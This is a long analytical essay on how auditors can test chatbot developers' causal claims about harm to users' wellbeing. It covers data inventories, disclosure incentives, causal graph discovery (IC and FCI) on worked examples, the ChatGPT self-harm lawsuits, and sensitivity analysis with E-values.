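This information is spread across several documents. Log schemas list the fields the software records for each event, such as the start of a conversation. Data dictionaries explain what the fields mean, but are often out of date. An experiment register lists the tests in which the company showed different users different versions of a product, with the dates and the outcomes it measured. Contracts with outside survey firms may point to data that the company's own systems don't hold.

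The inventory should include variables the company has calculated as well as those it has observed. A chatbot company may never have asked users their age or whether they are lonely, but it may run software that estimates both from their conversations. The auditor will want to know how large the errors in these estimates are, but an estimated age is still far better than none for finding out whether minors are at risk.

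Interviews provide information missing from the documents. Engineers know which data fields stopped working and when, and customer support staff know what people complain about when they close their accounts. The company's analysts are especially useful because they know which variables they use to predict who will stay, who will pay and who will need help. If they routinely adjust for a variable, the company will find it hard to argue that the variable is irrelevant to the audit.

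A developer could also leave items out of the inventory, so the auditor has to test it. The auditor can pick a few raw records at random and check that the inventory includes every field in them. The auditor can also read the code that writes the logs, interview staff from different teams separately, and compare the inventory with the company's research papers, patents and privacy notices, which may mention data that the inventory omits.

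An inventory might have changed NHTSA's evaluation. Tesla's data dictionary could have shown whether the cars logged their mileage when they installed Autosteer. The agency could then have insisted on that figure if it existed, or known from the start that it could calculate exact rates for only some of the cars.

### Which variables to demand

The inventory for a large product may contain thousands of entries, and most have no bearing on the claim. The auditor should demand the data on four groups of variables:

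- suspected common causes of the exposure and the outcome
- causes of each mediator that either side proposes
- variables that affect who enters or leaves the dataset
- variables that identify people who may be especially vulnerable

Every one of them should come with dates, so that the auditor can tell what happened before a person first used the product.

An auditor can find common causes without knowing the whole causal graph. In *A New Criterion for Confounder Selection* (2011), VanderWeele and Shpitser proved that if adjusting for some set of the variables measured before the exposure removes confounding, then so does adjusting for all of those variables that affect the exposure, the outcome or both. So the auditor only needs to ask whether each variable in the inventory might affect chatbot use or distress. The theorem doesn't help if an important common cause is missing from the inventory.

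A developer's incentive to disclose common causes depends on what it claims. If it claims that use does no harm, it will usually be glad to disclose them, because they help explain the correlation away. When it claims that a safeguard works, a hidden common cause may be the only thing supporting the claim, as users' caution was in the earlier example of the late-night limit. Auditors should therefore press hardest for common causes when the developer claims a benefit. They still need them for a no-harm claim, since a common cause can also mask a harm, for instance if healthier people use the chatbot most.

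The causes of a mediator matter because adjusting for the mediator can create a false correlation. Suppose heavy use and a stressful job both disrupt sleep, and the job also causes distress directly:

heavy use → poor sleep ← stressful job → distress

Among poor sleepers, heavy users are less likely to have stressful jobs, because their chatbot use may already explain their lost sleep. That alone will make them seem less distressed than other poor sleepers, so the chatbot will look better than it is. An auditor who has data on job stress can correct for this. Data on causes of poor sleep such as street noise is also worth demanding, because it can settle whether use affects sleep or sleep affects use, as described earlier.

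To see who and what the dataset leaves out, the auditor needs to know who closed an account, who declined to share data, who failed an age check, who answered a survey and when the logging failed. Legal or engineering teams often hold these variables separately from the wellbeing data, so a request for "all wellbeing data" would miss them.

The list includes vulnerable groups because effects in different groups can cancel out. Age is the obvious variable in the running case, and signs of an earlier crisis are another. The auditor should name these groups in the written claim before seeing results, because an auditor who tries enough groups may find an alarming difference by chance.

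An auditor who demands a variable doesn't have to adjust for it. If poor sleep turned out to be a mediator, for example, adjusting for it would be a mistake.

### Why not demand everything

The simplest demand would be for every variable in the inventory. The auditor then couldn't leave out a confounder by failing to think of it. A full demand also avoids revealing which explanations the auditor has thought of, as a selective one does.

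However, copying, cleaning and documenting thousands of variables takes months, and a small developer might not be able to afford it. The privacy risk is also high, because conversations with a chatbot can reveal illnesses, affairs and crimes, and a person's combination of age, location and hours of use may identify them even without a name. The auditor can reduce this risk by working on the developer's premises, or by sending code for the developer to run on the data, though the auditor then has to trust or check that the developer ran it faithfully. Replacing exact values with broad categories also protects people, but it can hide the effect the auditor is looking for, as the screen-time dispute showed.

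Too many variables also make the causal analysis harder. A sophisticated auditor has to consider every causal story that fits, each represented by a graph. Three variables allow 25 possible graphs, five allow 29,281, and ten allow more than four quintillion (4 × 10¹⁸). Data rule out most of these and computers can search them efficiently, but with a limited sample, each added variable means more independence tests and more chances of error. A developer that wanted to obstruct an audit could hand over every variable and leave the auditor to find the few that matter.

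A reasonable compromise is for the auditor to demand a complete inventory of variables but only the data that the four groups cover, plus a few columns chosen at random to check that the inventory describes them correctly. If the first analysis raises a new possibility, the auditor should be able to request more data and should record why.

Experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors sometimes have room to negotiate. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of a model's inner workings each could see, how many queries it could make and how much computing capacity it had. Queries and computing capacity mattered more than access to the model's internals for estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently, but access to internals was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped the model's real answers for others. Both tests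 used small classifiers, and a query is not a user record. Still, an auditor testing a claim about harm in users' lives could reasonably give up some access to the model, which developers guard as a trade secret, in return for better data on users.

### When silence counts against the developer

If a developer refuses to supply a variable, the auditor has to decide what to infer from the refusal. Economists have a famous argument, called unravelling, that the auditor should assume the worst. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both made this argument in 1981.

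Suppose every developer has a safety score from 1 to 5, with each score equally common. Developers can't lie about the score but can keep it secret, and each wants the auditor to think its score is high. If everyone stayed silent, the auditor would expect a 3, so developers with a 4 or 5 would do better to disclose. The silent developers would then have scores of 1, 2 and 3, which average 2, so those with a 3 would disclose as well. The average would then fall to 1.5, and those with a 2 would disclose. Only developers with a 1 have no reason to disclose, so the auditor can treat silence as a 1.

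Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested almost exactly this game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it. The other guessed the number and earned more for accurate guesses, while the first player earned more when the guess was high. Players mostly revealed high numbers but often kept low ones secret. Keeping them secret earned these players more, because the guessers were not suspicious enough and guessed too high when they saw nothing. The guessers became more sceptical when they learned the true number after each round. Auditors rarely get that feedback, because they may never find out what a withheld column contained.

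Ronald Dye raised a more basic objection in 1985. The developer may be silent because it has nothing to disclose. Suppose half of all developers never measured their score. If those with a 1 or a 2 also stay silent, the average score among the silent is

(0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) / (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 2.57.

Developers with a score of 1 or 2 gain by staying silent, because they then look the same as developers who have no score. The unravelling therefore stops before they disclose. An auditor who assumed the worst of every silent developer would usually be wrong, because 71 percent of them have nothing to disclose.

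Now suppose that only 5 percent lack a score. If developers with a 1 are the only others to stay silent, the average among the silent is

(0.05 × 3 + 0.19 × 1) / (0.05 + 0.19) = 1.42.

Developers with a 2 now do better to disclose it. The more certain the auditor is that the data exist, the less a developer can gain by withholding them. An inventory gives the auditor that certainty one variable at a time. If it shows that the company has recorded users' sleep since 2024, the company can no longer pass for one that never measured sleep.

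Variables are harder to interpret than scores, however. A score of 5 is good news for any developer, but whether a variable is good news depends on the other variables and on the causal story. In the model by Burkovskaya and Starkov, each disclosed variable also costs the sender something, so an honest developer may leave out a harmless variable simply because it doesn't need it. An auditor should read little into what a developer fails to volunteer. A refusal after a specific request is much more telling, and the auditor can fairly hold it against the developer if:

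- the inventory, or other good evidence, shows that the variable exists for the relevant people and dates
- the auditor asked for it by name and explained how it bears on the claim
- the developer could have supplied it lawfully and at reasonable cost, including through a secure room or another arrangement that protects privacy

Whether an auditor can force the developer to comply is a separate, legal matter.

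A developer's refusal to disclose a variable is not proof of harm. The auditor should assume that the missing variable takes whichever values consistent with the disclosed data are least favourable to the claim. If the claim still holds, the refusal does not matter. Otherwise, the developer has failed to support its claim and can fix this by handing over the data.

This rule would backfire if a developer could escape it by not recording anything. A company that expects auditors to ask about sleep might delete that field from its logs, and its inventory would then truthfully show that it has no such data. If the regulator refuses by default, deleting the field doesn't help the company, because a missing confounder leaves its no-harm claim unproven whether the company hid the variable or never measured it. A regulator that approves by default gives developers a reason not to collect data, so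 it also needs to specify some variables that they must record. The inventory should also list the fields that the company has deleted or stopped collecting, with dates and reasons, so that an auditor can see whether a field disappeared shortly before the audit.

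## Testing the developer's causal graph against the data

Once the auditor has the variables it asked for, it can test the graph that the developer proposes to explain them:

1. List the independencies and correlations that the graph implies.
2. Check both lists against the data.
3. Find the rival graphs that pass the same checks.
4. Look for a further variable on which the surviving graphs disagree.

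The first two steps can only reject a graph. A developer that chooses its graph after looking at the data will pass them easily, so the outcome usually depends on the last two steps.

### A graph that passes

In an invented case, a chatbot has 10,000 users, half of them heavy users. The developer discloses use, social isolation and severe distress.

| | Users | Isolated | In severe distress |
|---|---|---|---|
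| Heavy users | 5,000 | 3,000 (60%) | 340 |
| Light users | 5,000 | 1,000 (20%) | 180 |

At either level of use, 10 percent of isolated people and 2 percent of everyone else are in severe distress. The 340 cases among heavy users therefore consist of 300 isolated people and 40 others, and the 180 among light users consist of 100 isolated people and 80 others.

The developer says that isolation is a common cause. Isolated people turn to the chatbot for company, and isolation also makes them distressed:

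heavy use ← isolation → distress

The developer's graph is consistent with the data. The only independence it implies is between use and distress among people who are equally isolated, and the data show this independence. All three pairs of variables are also correlated overall, as the graph implies.

Two of the other 24 possible graphs over three variables also fit the data, for the same reason as in the earlier sleep example. In one, distress causes isolation, which causes use. In the other, heavy use causes isolation, which causes distress. Use accounts for 160 extra cases (340 − 180) in this second graph, but for none in the first or in the developer's graph. A sophisticated auditor would not accept the no-harm claim at this point, but would have no grounds for finding harm either.

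### The Inductive Causation algorithm

An auditor could check 25 graphs by hand, but four variables allow 543. The Inductive Causation (IC) algorithm, which comes from the work of Verma and Pearl, finds all the consistent stories without going through the graphs one at a time. Burkovskaya and Starkov use it to work out what a sophisticated receiver can conclude. It has three steps:

1. For each pair of variables, search for a separating set among the other variables, including the empty set. If there is none, draw a line between the pair.
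2. Look at every trio a – b – c in which a and c have no line between them. If a and c are independent with some set of other variables held fixed, but become correlated when b joins that set, b is a collider. Point both lines at b.
3. Point each remaining line in one direction if the opposite direction would create a collider that step 2 would have found, or would close a loop. Repeat until nothing changes.

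The lines that end up with arrowheads are the compelled links. The rest can point either way, as long as they create no new collider or loop.

With the developer's three columns, step 1 produces use – isolation – distress. Step 2 finds no collider, because use and distress are correlated overall but independent when isolation is held fixed, and a collider would produce the reverse pattern. Step 3 needs an existing arrow to orient other lines, so it adds none. The algorithm returns two lines without arrowheads, which represent the three graphs above.

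### A fourth variable that refutes the developer's graph

To choose between those graphs, the auditor can ask for data on a cause of isolation other than chatbot use. Suppose this variable, z, records whether someone has moved to a new town in the last few years. Half of heavy users and half of light users have moved, and moving affects distress only by isolating people.

| Share isolated | Moved (z) | Did not move |
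|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 80% | 40% |
| Light users | 30% | 10% |

Overall, 55 percent of movers and 25 percent of other users are isolated. If isolation drives people to the chatbot, as the developer's graph implies, movers should include more heavy users. The auditor can calculate how many more. Heavy users make up 75 percent of isolated people and a third of everyone else, so the graph implies these shares of heavy users:

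- among movers: 0.55 × 75 + 0.45 × 33.3 = 56 percent
- among others: 0.25 × 75 + 0.75 × 33.3 = 44 percent

The same kind of calculation for the other graphs shows that this one variable separates all three.

| | Heavy users among movers and others | Severe distress among movers and others |
|---|---|---|
| heavy use ← isolation → distress (the developer's graph) | 56% and 44% | 6.4% and 4.0% |
| distress → isolation → heavy use | 56% and 44% | 5.2% and 5.2% |
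| heavy use → isolation → distress | 50% and 50% | 6.4% and 4.0% |
| Data | 50% and 50% | 6.4% and 4.0% |

Use and z are independent in the whole population, but not among people who are equally isolated. Of the isolated heavy users, 67 percent have moved (2,000 of 3,000), compared with 75 percent of the isolated light users (750 of 1,000). Among people who are not isolated, 25 percent of heavy users and 44 percent of light users have moved. Heavy use can't explain why a light user is isolated, so a recent move is more often part of the reason.

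This is a collider's pattern, so step 2 of the IC algorithm now gives heavy use → isolation ← z. Step 3 points the last line from isolation to distress, because the opposite arrow would create another collider at isolation, which the data rule out. Only one of the 543 graphs is left, and in it heavy use causes distress. Because heavy use causes isolation in that graph, no choice of columns could have compelled an arrow from isolation to heavy use.

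The developer can keep its graph only by claiming that moving also directly reduces chatbot use, perhaps because movers are busy, by exactly enough to cancel the 12-point gap. The data can't rule this out, but the assumption of faithfulness does. An auditor who doesn't want to rely on that assumption can look for a second cause of isolation, such as a bereavement. If that cause is also unrelated to chatbot use, the developer must claim a second exact cancellation.

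### Allowing for hidden causes

The IC algorithm assumes that no missing variable affects two of the disclosed ones. A developer that has lost its first graph can therefore offer another with a variable nobody measured:

heavy use ← social anxiety → isolation → distress

In this causal graph, social anxiety leads people to avoid company and also to find a chatbot easier to talk to. The graph fits all four columns of the data perfectly, and in it, using the chatbot does no harm.

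Two extensions of the algorithm allow for such variables. One is IC*, which Pearl describes in his textbook *Causality*. The other is Fast Causal Inference (FCI), which Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines introduced in *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993). Both begin much as IC does, but they draw a weaker conclusion from an arrowhead. An arrowhead at isolation, on the line from use, now means only that isolation does not cause use. The line could stand for an effect of use on isolation, a hidden common cause of the two, or both. FCI marks the undecided end of a line with a small circle, so its result for the four columns is:

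heavy use ○→ isolation ←○ z, and isolation → distress

The developer's first graph is still wrong even if hidden variables are added. If isolation affected use, then z would also be correlated with use, because z is correlated with isolation, whatever the reason for that correlation.

The arrow from isolation to distress has no circle, so it represents a real effect. If some hidden variable caused both isolation and distress, movers and other users would differ in distress even when they were equally isolated, but they don't. The auditor and the developer can now dispute only whether using the chatbot isolates people.

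FCI cannot determine from these columns how many of the 160 extra cases of isolation chatbot use caused, so it does not prove harm. Use may account for all of them or none. It may even account for more than 160, if the heaviest users are naturally sociable and would otherwise have been less isolated than light users.

The regulator can next ask for a variable that affects how much people use the chatbot. Suppose the chatbot came preinstalled on half of the users' phones, and 60 percent of those people are heavy users, compared with 40 percent of the rest. If use causes isolation and the two have no common cause, 44 percent of people with the preinstalled app will be isolated (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20), compared with 36 percent of the others, but there will be no difference among people with the same level of use. If social anxiety is the whole explanation, 40 percent of both groups will be isolated.

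The first result would complete the case against the developer. The phone came before the use, so use cannot have caused it, and that fact lets FCI replace the circle with a plain arrow from use to isolation. The second result would clear the developer. If social anxiety and a real effect of use are both present, the two groups will differ even at the same level of use, and the auditor will do better with an experiment that randomises use.

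### The false proof that a safeguard works

In the earlier example, a developer used job loss to make a useless limit on late-night use appear to reduce distress. The only causal graph consistent with the data was limit → distress ← job loss, in which both the limit and job loss affect distress.

FCI finds the same collider but outputs limit ○→ distress ←○ job loss. The circle at the limit means that a hidden trait, in this case caution, could produce the whole correlation. The auditor learns only that distress doesn't make people switch the limit on or off. To get an arrow without a circle, the developer would have to supply variables like the two causes of the limit described earlier, the random reminder and the phone display. A limit that had no effect on distress would not get that arrow even with those variables.

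By contrast, the simplest honest proof of a no-harm claim still works under FCI. In the free-month example, a random offer raised use but was unrelated to distress. FCI therefore puts an arrowhead at use on the edge between use and distress, which means that use does not cause distress. It also avoids the false arrow from distress to use that IC can draw in this example.

An auditor therefore has good reason to use the version that allows for hidden causes. It removes an easy way to prove a false benefit, and an innocent developer can still prove its innocence with a single well-chosen variable. However, more audits will be inconclusive, including some where the product is harmful or the safeguard works, so more will depend on the default decision.

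### Arguments about causation in the chatbot lawsuits

The lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm involve the same disputes about earlier illness and isolation. But statistical independence is a property of a population, so no algorithm can test it on one person's case. The court has to rely on transcripts, dates and expert opinion.

In the Raine case, OpenAI's main argument is that the risk factors came first. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the company's response to the suit includes "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances". Claims Journal (2025) reports that the company also told the court ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

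His parents describe isolation as a result of using the chatbot. In their complaint, quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2025), they say ChatGPT was "drawing him away from his real-life support system". The parents of Zane Shamblin describe a more explicit causal chain. According to the law firm McGuireWoods's (2025) summary of their complaint, Shamblin was a successful student from a loving family who started using ChatGPT for homework. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to isolate himself, and that the isolation made him psychologically dependent on it, which led to severe depression.

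Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes another plaintiff, who accepts that he already had bipolar disorder but says ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions when he shared them with it.

| Argument | Causal story | Data on many users that would help test it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on Raine | earlier risk factors → self-harm, with no arrow from use | Distress recorded before first use, and how it changed afterwards |
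| The Raine and Shamblin families | use → isolation → worsening mental health | Contact with friends and family before and after use began |
| The man with bipolar disorder | illness → severe delusions ← use | The course of the illness in similar patients with and without chatbot use |

Earlier distress is a serious objection to a claim that ChatGPT created someone's suicidal thoughts, but a much weaker one to a claim that it made them worse, because an illness and a chatbot can both contribute to the same outcome. Under California's standard jury instructions, a defendant's conduct must have been a substantial factor in the harm but need not have been the only cause. Earlier illness may also make a chatbot more dangerous to a user, as the bipolar plaintiff alleges.

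The order of events also differs between cases. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, says he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and other everyday purposes in 2023. According to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), the family alleges in the suit that he began expressing suicidal thoughts only in late March 2026, after his conversations with ChatGPT turned to dark philosophical themes. If that is right, OpenAI could not answer this suit as it answered the Raines', though something else that arose at about the same time could still have been the cause.

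Both sides in the Raine case quote figures that favour them. OpenAI counts the times ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help. The complaint, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, says that OpenAI's monitoring flagged more than 200 instances of Raine mentioning suicide, and that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. All these counts could be accurate, but none of them shows how the messages affected him. Some of ChatGPT's mentions may also have been part of its advice to seek help.

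Plaintiffs can also have reasons to exclude a possible common cause. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports that in the related litigation over social media, companies and teenagers argued about whether jurors should hear of alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes. A judge may exclude such evidence because it could prejudice a jury, but an auditor estimating an effect across a population would want it, with suitable privacy protections.

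### The state of the cases in late 2026

Many of the California suits now form one coordinated proceeding. San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), an order on the request to coordinate them, lists suits first filed in Los Angeles and San Francisco. In July, plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge that the number of suits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' leadership team in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Focal News reports that the proceeding included 33 suits by December 1.

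A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. The company could win that argument without any finding about whether ChatGPT caused harm.

Other cases are proceeding separately. In April, a federal judge refused to pause a wrongful death suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight state attorneys general sued on October 14. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims about products that were harmful.

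The state suits resemble an audit more than the private suits do, because they concern what the company said about its products in general. A state trying to show that a safety claim was unfounded has reason to ask what the company knew about all its users.

### Where graph testing fails on real data

The isolation example depended on knowing exactly which variables were independent. An auditor with a limited sample has to infer this from statistical tests, which can miss a real correlation.

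Suppose use causes isolation and distress, but the developer discloses data on only 500 randomly chosen users out of 10,000. The auditor would expect about 17 distressed people among the 250 heavy users and 9 among the 250 light users. That difference is not statistically significant, so the algorithm would treat use and distress as independent. It would still detect the links between use and isolation and between isolation and distress, because they are stronger.

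The usual implementation of step 2 infers that the middle variable is a collider whenever the two outer variables are independent without holding it fixed. So it would return heavy use → isolation ← distress, a graph in which the chatbot causes no distress. A harmful product would pass even though the auditor had accurate data on every variable that matters.

Two checks would catch this. First, if isolation were really a collider, use and distress would be correlated when isolation is held fixed, and the auditor would find no sign of that. Second, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in distress would run from about −0.7 to 7.1 percentage points, so the data could not rule out a large harm. An auditor should erase a line from the causal graph only when the interval excludes any correlation large enough to matter.

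An auditor who insists on seeing every correlation a graph implies can also reject a correct graph. In the isolation example, the correct graph implies that use and z are correlated among distressed people, but 61.8 percent of the distressed heavy users have moved, compared with 61.1 percent of the distressed light users. The gap is this small even though nobody chose the numbers to make effects cancel, and no test could detect it among the 520 people concerned.

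Measurement errors create false links. If a survey records isolation wrongly for one user in ten, then among users recorded as isolated, 9.4 percent of heavy users and 7.5 percent of light users are in distress. Holding recorded isolation fixed no longer removes the correlation between use and distress, so the algorithm draws a direct line between them. A developer whose common-cause graph was right would fail the test because its survey was imprecise.

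The number of tests also grows quickly with the number of variables. Four variables require up to 24 tests, ten require up to 11,520, and twenty require almost 50 million. Practical versions save time by trying small separating sets first and not retesting a pair of variables after removing the line between them. An early mistake can then change the direction of arrows elsewhere in the graph.

Continuous variables such as hours of use make testing harder, because few people share exactly the same value. Shah and Peters (2020), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that any test that limits false alarms to 5 percent for every possible distribution of the data has at most a 5 percent chance of detecting any real dependence. Analysts therefore have to assume something about how smoothly the variables are related, and a developer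 that runs the tests itself can choose the assumption that suits it.

More data help but do not remove the problem. Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003) proved in *Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* that, if hidden common causes are possible and the only assumption about cancelling effects is faithfulness, which rules out only exact cancellation, no sample size guarantees a low risk of error for every possible graph. However large the sample, effects can cancel closely enough to make the results misleading.

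An auditor can test how fragile a result is by rerunning the algorithm on many random resamples of the users, and with stricter and looser thresholds for calling two variables independent. An arrow that appears in 95 of 100 resamples deserves more trust than one that appears in 60. But resampling does not reveal a badly measured variable, because every resample contains the same errors.

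## Calculating how much an undisclosed variable could change the result

If a developer refuses to supply a variable, or never recorded it, the auditor cannot adjust for it but can calculate how strongly it would have to be related to both use and distress to overturn the result. Statisticians first developed this kind of calculation during the dispute over tobacco.

### Fisher's objection and Cornfield's reply

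In the early 1950s, British researchers compared about 1,500 lung cancer patients with a similar number of other hospital patients. Cigarette smokers, especially heavy ones, were more common among those with cancer. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, the statistician R. A. Fisher (1958) objected that the correlation could have other explanations. A pre-cancerous condition, which involves mild chronic inflammation, might lead people to smoke. Or something else might cause both smoking and cancer, and Fisher suggested genes, which might differ between smokers and non-smokers. A randomised experiment could rule out both explanations, but researchers could not force a thousand teenagers to smoke thirty cigarettes a day.

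In *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959), Jerome Cornfield, William Haenszel and colleagues calculated how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to explain the link between smoking and the disease. If smoking were harmless and only carriers of a certain gene got lung cancer, smokers could get it ten times as often as non-smokers only if the gene were ten times as common among smokers. If people without the gene sometimes got lung cancer too, the gene would have to be more than ten times as common among smokers.

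In one study of 187,783 men, regular smokers died of lung cancer 10.73 times as often as other men. To explain that difference on its own, Fisher's gene would have to be at least 10.73 times as common among smokers. Anyone who blamed a gene now had to explain why it was so unevenly distributed, though the calculation did not rule out such a gene. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a review of open problems in causal inference, calls this argument the first and arguably the most successful application of sensitivity analysis, the study of how far a conclusion depends on its assumptions.

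### The bounding factor and the E-value

Cornfield's condition accounts only for how common the hidden trait is in each group. A stricter test also accounts for how much the trait raises the risk.

Suppose chatbot use is harmless, but a hidden trait is *a* times as common among heavy users as among light users, and multiplies anyone's risk of distress by *b*. If a share *p* of heavy users have the trait, then so do *p/a* of light users. The risk among heavy users divided by the risk among light users, called the risk ratio, is then

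[1 + (b − 1)p] / [1 + (b − 1)p/a].

This fraction grows as *p* grows, so it is largest when every heavy user has the trait (p = 1). It then equals

B = ab / (a + b − 1).

Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, call B the bounding factor. They prove that the same limit holds for any number of hidden variables of any type, even if they change the effect of the exposure. Dividing an observed risk ratio by B gives the lowest true ratio possible with hidden variables of that strength.

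The E-value summarises this in one number. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, define it as the smallest value that *a* and *b* could both take and still explain the whole observed ratio. Setting a = b = E and B = RR, the observed risk ratio, gives E² − 2RR × E + RR = 0, so

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

In the isolation example from the previous section, heavy users were 1.89 times as likely as light users to be in severe distress. The E-value is 1.89 + √(1.89 × 0.89), or about 3.2. If the developer had withheld the data on isolation, the auditor would still know that a hidden common cause could explain this ratio only if *a* and *b* were both at least 3.2, or if one was smaller and the other larger. Isolation meets this condition because it was three times as common among heavy users and multiplied the risk by five, so B is 15/7, or 2.14, which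 is greater than 1.89. A trait with ratios of 2 and 2 would leave a true ratio of at least 1.42.

The E-value for smoking is about 21. If a gene were 10.73 times as common among smokers and multiplied the risk of cancer by 10.73, the true risk ratio for smoking would still be at least 1.91.

A large dataset doesn't necessarily produce a large E-value. VanderWeele and Ding describe a report in which breastfed children had 0.80 times the risk of leukaemia, with a p-value below 0.001. A hidden factor associated with both breastfeeding and leukaemia by risk ratios of only 1.8 each could explain that result. A company with 100 million users can estimate a weak correlation very precisely and still have little evidence about its cause.

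### How a null result can hide a harm

A hidden variable can also mask a harm. Suppose heavy use of a chatbot requires a paid subscription, so a quarter of heavy users have money worries, compared with half of light users. Suppose also that heavy use raises everyone's risk of distress by half.

| Risk of distress | Light use | Heavy use |
|---|---|---|
| No money worries | 2% | 3% |
| Money worries | 10% | 15% |
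| All users | 6% | 6% |

If the developer has never recorded money worries, it can truthfully report a risk ratio of 1.0. Adjusting for age and sex would not help if they were unrelated to money worries.

To find how strong a hidden factor must be to mask a given harm, the auditor divides the risk ratio for that harm by the reported ratio and calculates the E-value of the result. For a true ratio of 1.5 and a reported ratio of 1.0, the E-value is 1.5 + √(1.5 × 0.5), or about 2.4. So a factor that multiplied the risk of distress by 2.4 and was 2.4 times as common among light users could hide a 50 percent increase. Money worries could also hide it, because although they are only twice as common among light users, they multiply the risk by five.

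The table shows the largest true risk ratio that a reported ratio of 1.0 could hide, using bounding factors from Ding and VanderWeele.

| How many times as common the hidden factor is among light users | It multiplies risk by 1.5 | By 2 | By 3 | By 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.12 | 1.20 | 1.29 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 1.29 | 1.50 | 1.80 | 2.14 |
| 5 | 1.36 | 1.67 | 2.14 | 2.78 |

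The smaller the harm a regulator wants to rule out, the weaker the factor that can hide it. If 6 percent of light users are in distress, an increase of one percentage point gives a risk ratio of 1.17, and a factor with ratios of 1.6 could hide it.

VanderWeele and Ding cite a study of antidepressants in pregnancy that found a risk ratio of 1.06 for heart defects in infants, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.22. A hidden factor with ratios of 1.5 could have reduced a true ratio of 1.20 to that figure. They warn that the E-value cannot establish that there is no effect. *A sensitivity analysis for non-inferiority studies with non-randomised data* (2025) adapts the E-value to studies meant to show that a treatment is not unacceptably worse than an existing one, where a similar problem arises.

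### Comparing the hidden variable with disclosed ones

Whether a ratio of 2.4 is plausible depends on the subject. VanderWeele and Ding say that effects of two- or threefold occasionally occur in biomedical and social research but are not particularly common. They suggest that researchers also calculate how omitting each measured variable would have changed the result.

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, developed a way to make such comparisons in regressions. Their method uses the partial R², the share of the remaining variation that a variable explains after the analyst has accounted for the others. For a hidden variable, write R²(use) for its share of the remaining variation in use, and R²(distress) for its share of the remaining variation in distress, with use held fixed too. The largest bias it can cause is

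√[R²(distress) × R²(use) / (1 − R²(use))] × (SD of distress / SD of use),

where both standard deviations (SD) measure the variation that the disclosed variables leave unexplained.

Suppose the developer in the isolation example discloses isolation and finds no remaining effect of use on distress. The ratio of the standard deviations is about 0.48. A hidden variable that explained 5 percent of the remaining variation in use and 1 percent of the remaining variation in distress could mask an effect of √(0.01 × 0.05 / 0.95) × 0.48 = 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points. Isolation itself explains 17 percent of the variation in use and 2.6 percent of the variation in distress among people with the same level of use. So a variable much weaker than isolation could hide an increase that exceeds a harm threshold of one percentage point.

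Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett illustrate the method in *sensemakr* with a survey of refugees from Darfur. People injured in attacks on their villages held somewhat more favourable attitudes to peace than others, by 0.097 on an index. The robustness value is 13.9 percent, meaning that a hidden variable would have to explain that share of the remaining variation in both injury and attitudes to remove the difference. Women were attacked more often and held different attitudes, so gender is a natural benchmark. A hidden variable as strong as gender would reduce the estimate only to 0.075, and one three times as strong to 0.03.

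However, how robust a result looks depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. A hidden variable only a fifth as strong as the refugees' home villages would reverse the result. Cinelli and colleagues consider such a variable unlikely, because villages differed greatly in how heavily they were attacked and the analysis already compares people from the same village. But a developer that chose its own benchmark could pick a weak variable and declare its result robust.

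The developer may also have withheld the strongest variable because it was the strongest. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) notes that there is no inherent reason to assume that bias from observed variables reveals the bias from unobserved ones. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) adds that some earlier methods can give wrong answers about robustness when the disclosed variables are correlated with the omitted ones. They usually would be correlated in the running example, since poor sleep, loneliness and unemployment tend to go together. The auditor should therefore benchmark against the strongest predictors in the developer's data inventory. If the developer can't hand over one of these for privacy reasons, it could run the auditor's code and report the variable's partial R².

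### What is wrong with E-values

An E-value does not measure how likely a hidden factor of that strength is. Its interpretation also depends on which variables the analyst has already adjusted for. VanderWeele and Ding compare two studies with the same E-value of 2.5. The first adjusts for education, income, occupation and wealth, while the second adjusts only for whether someone went to college. The first is more robust, because a hidden factor would need ratios of 2.5 beyond everything those four variables explain.

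The E-value can make a result look too fragile because the bounding factor assumes the worst possible distribution of the trait, in which every heavy user has it. A rare trait would cause less bias.

The E-value can also make a result look too secure, because readers tend to imagine a single hidden variable. A hidden trait with both ratios equal to 1.5 can distort a risk ratio by a factor of at most 1.125. But six independent traits of that strength could distort it by 1.125⁶, or about 2.03, which would be enough to explain the ratio of 1.89 even though each trait's ratios are well below the E-value of 3.2.

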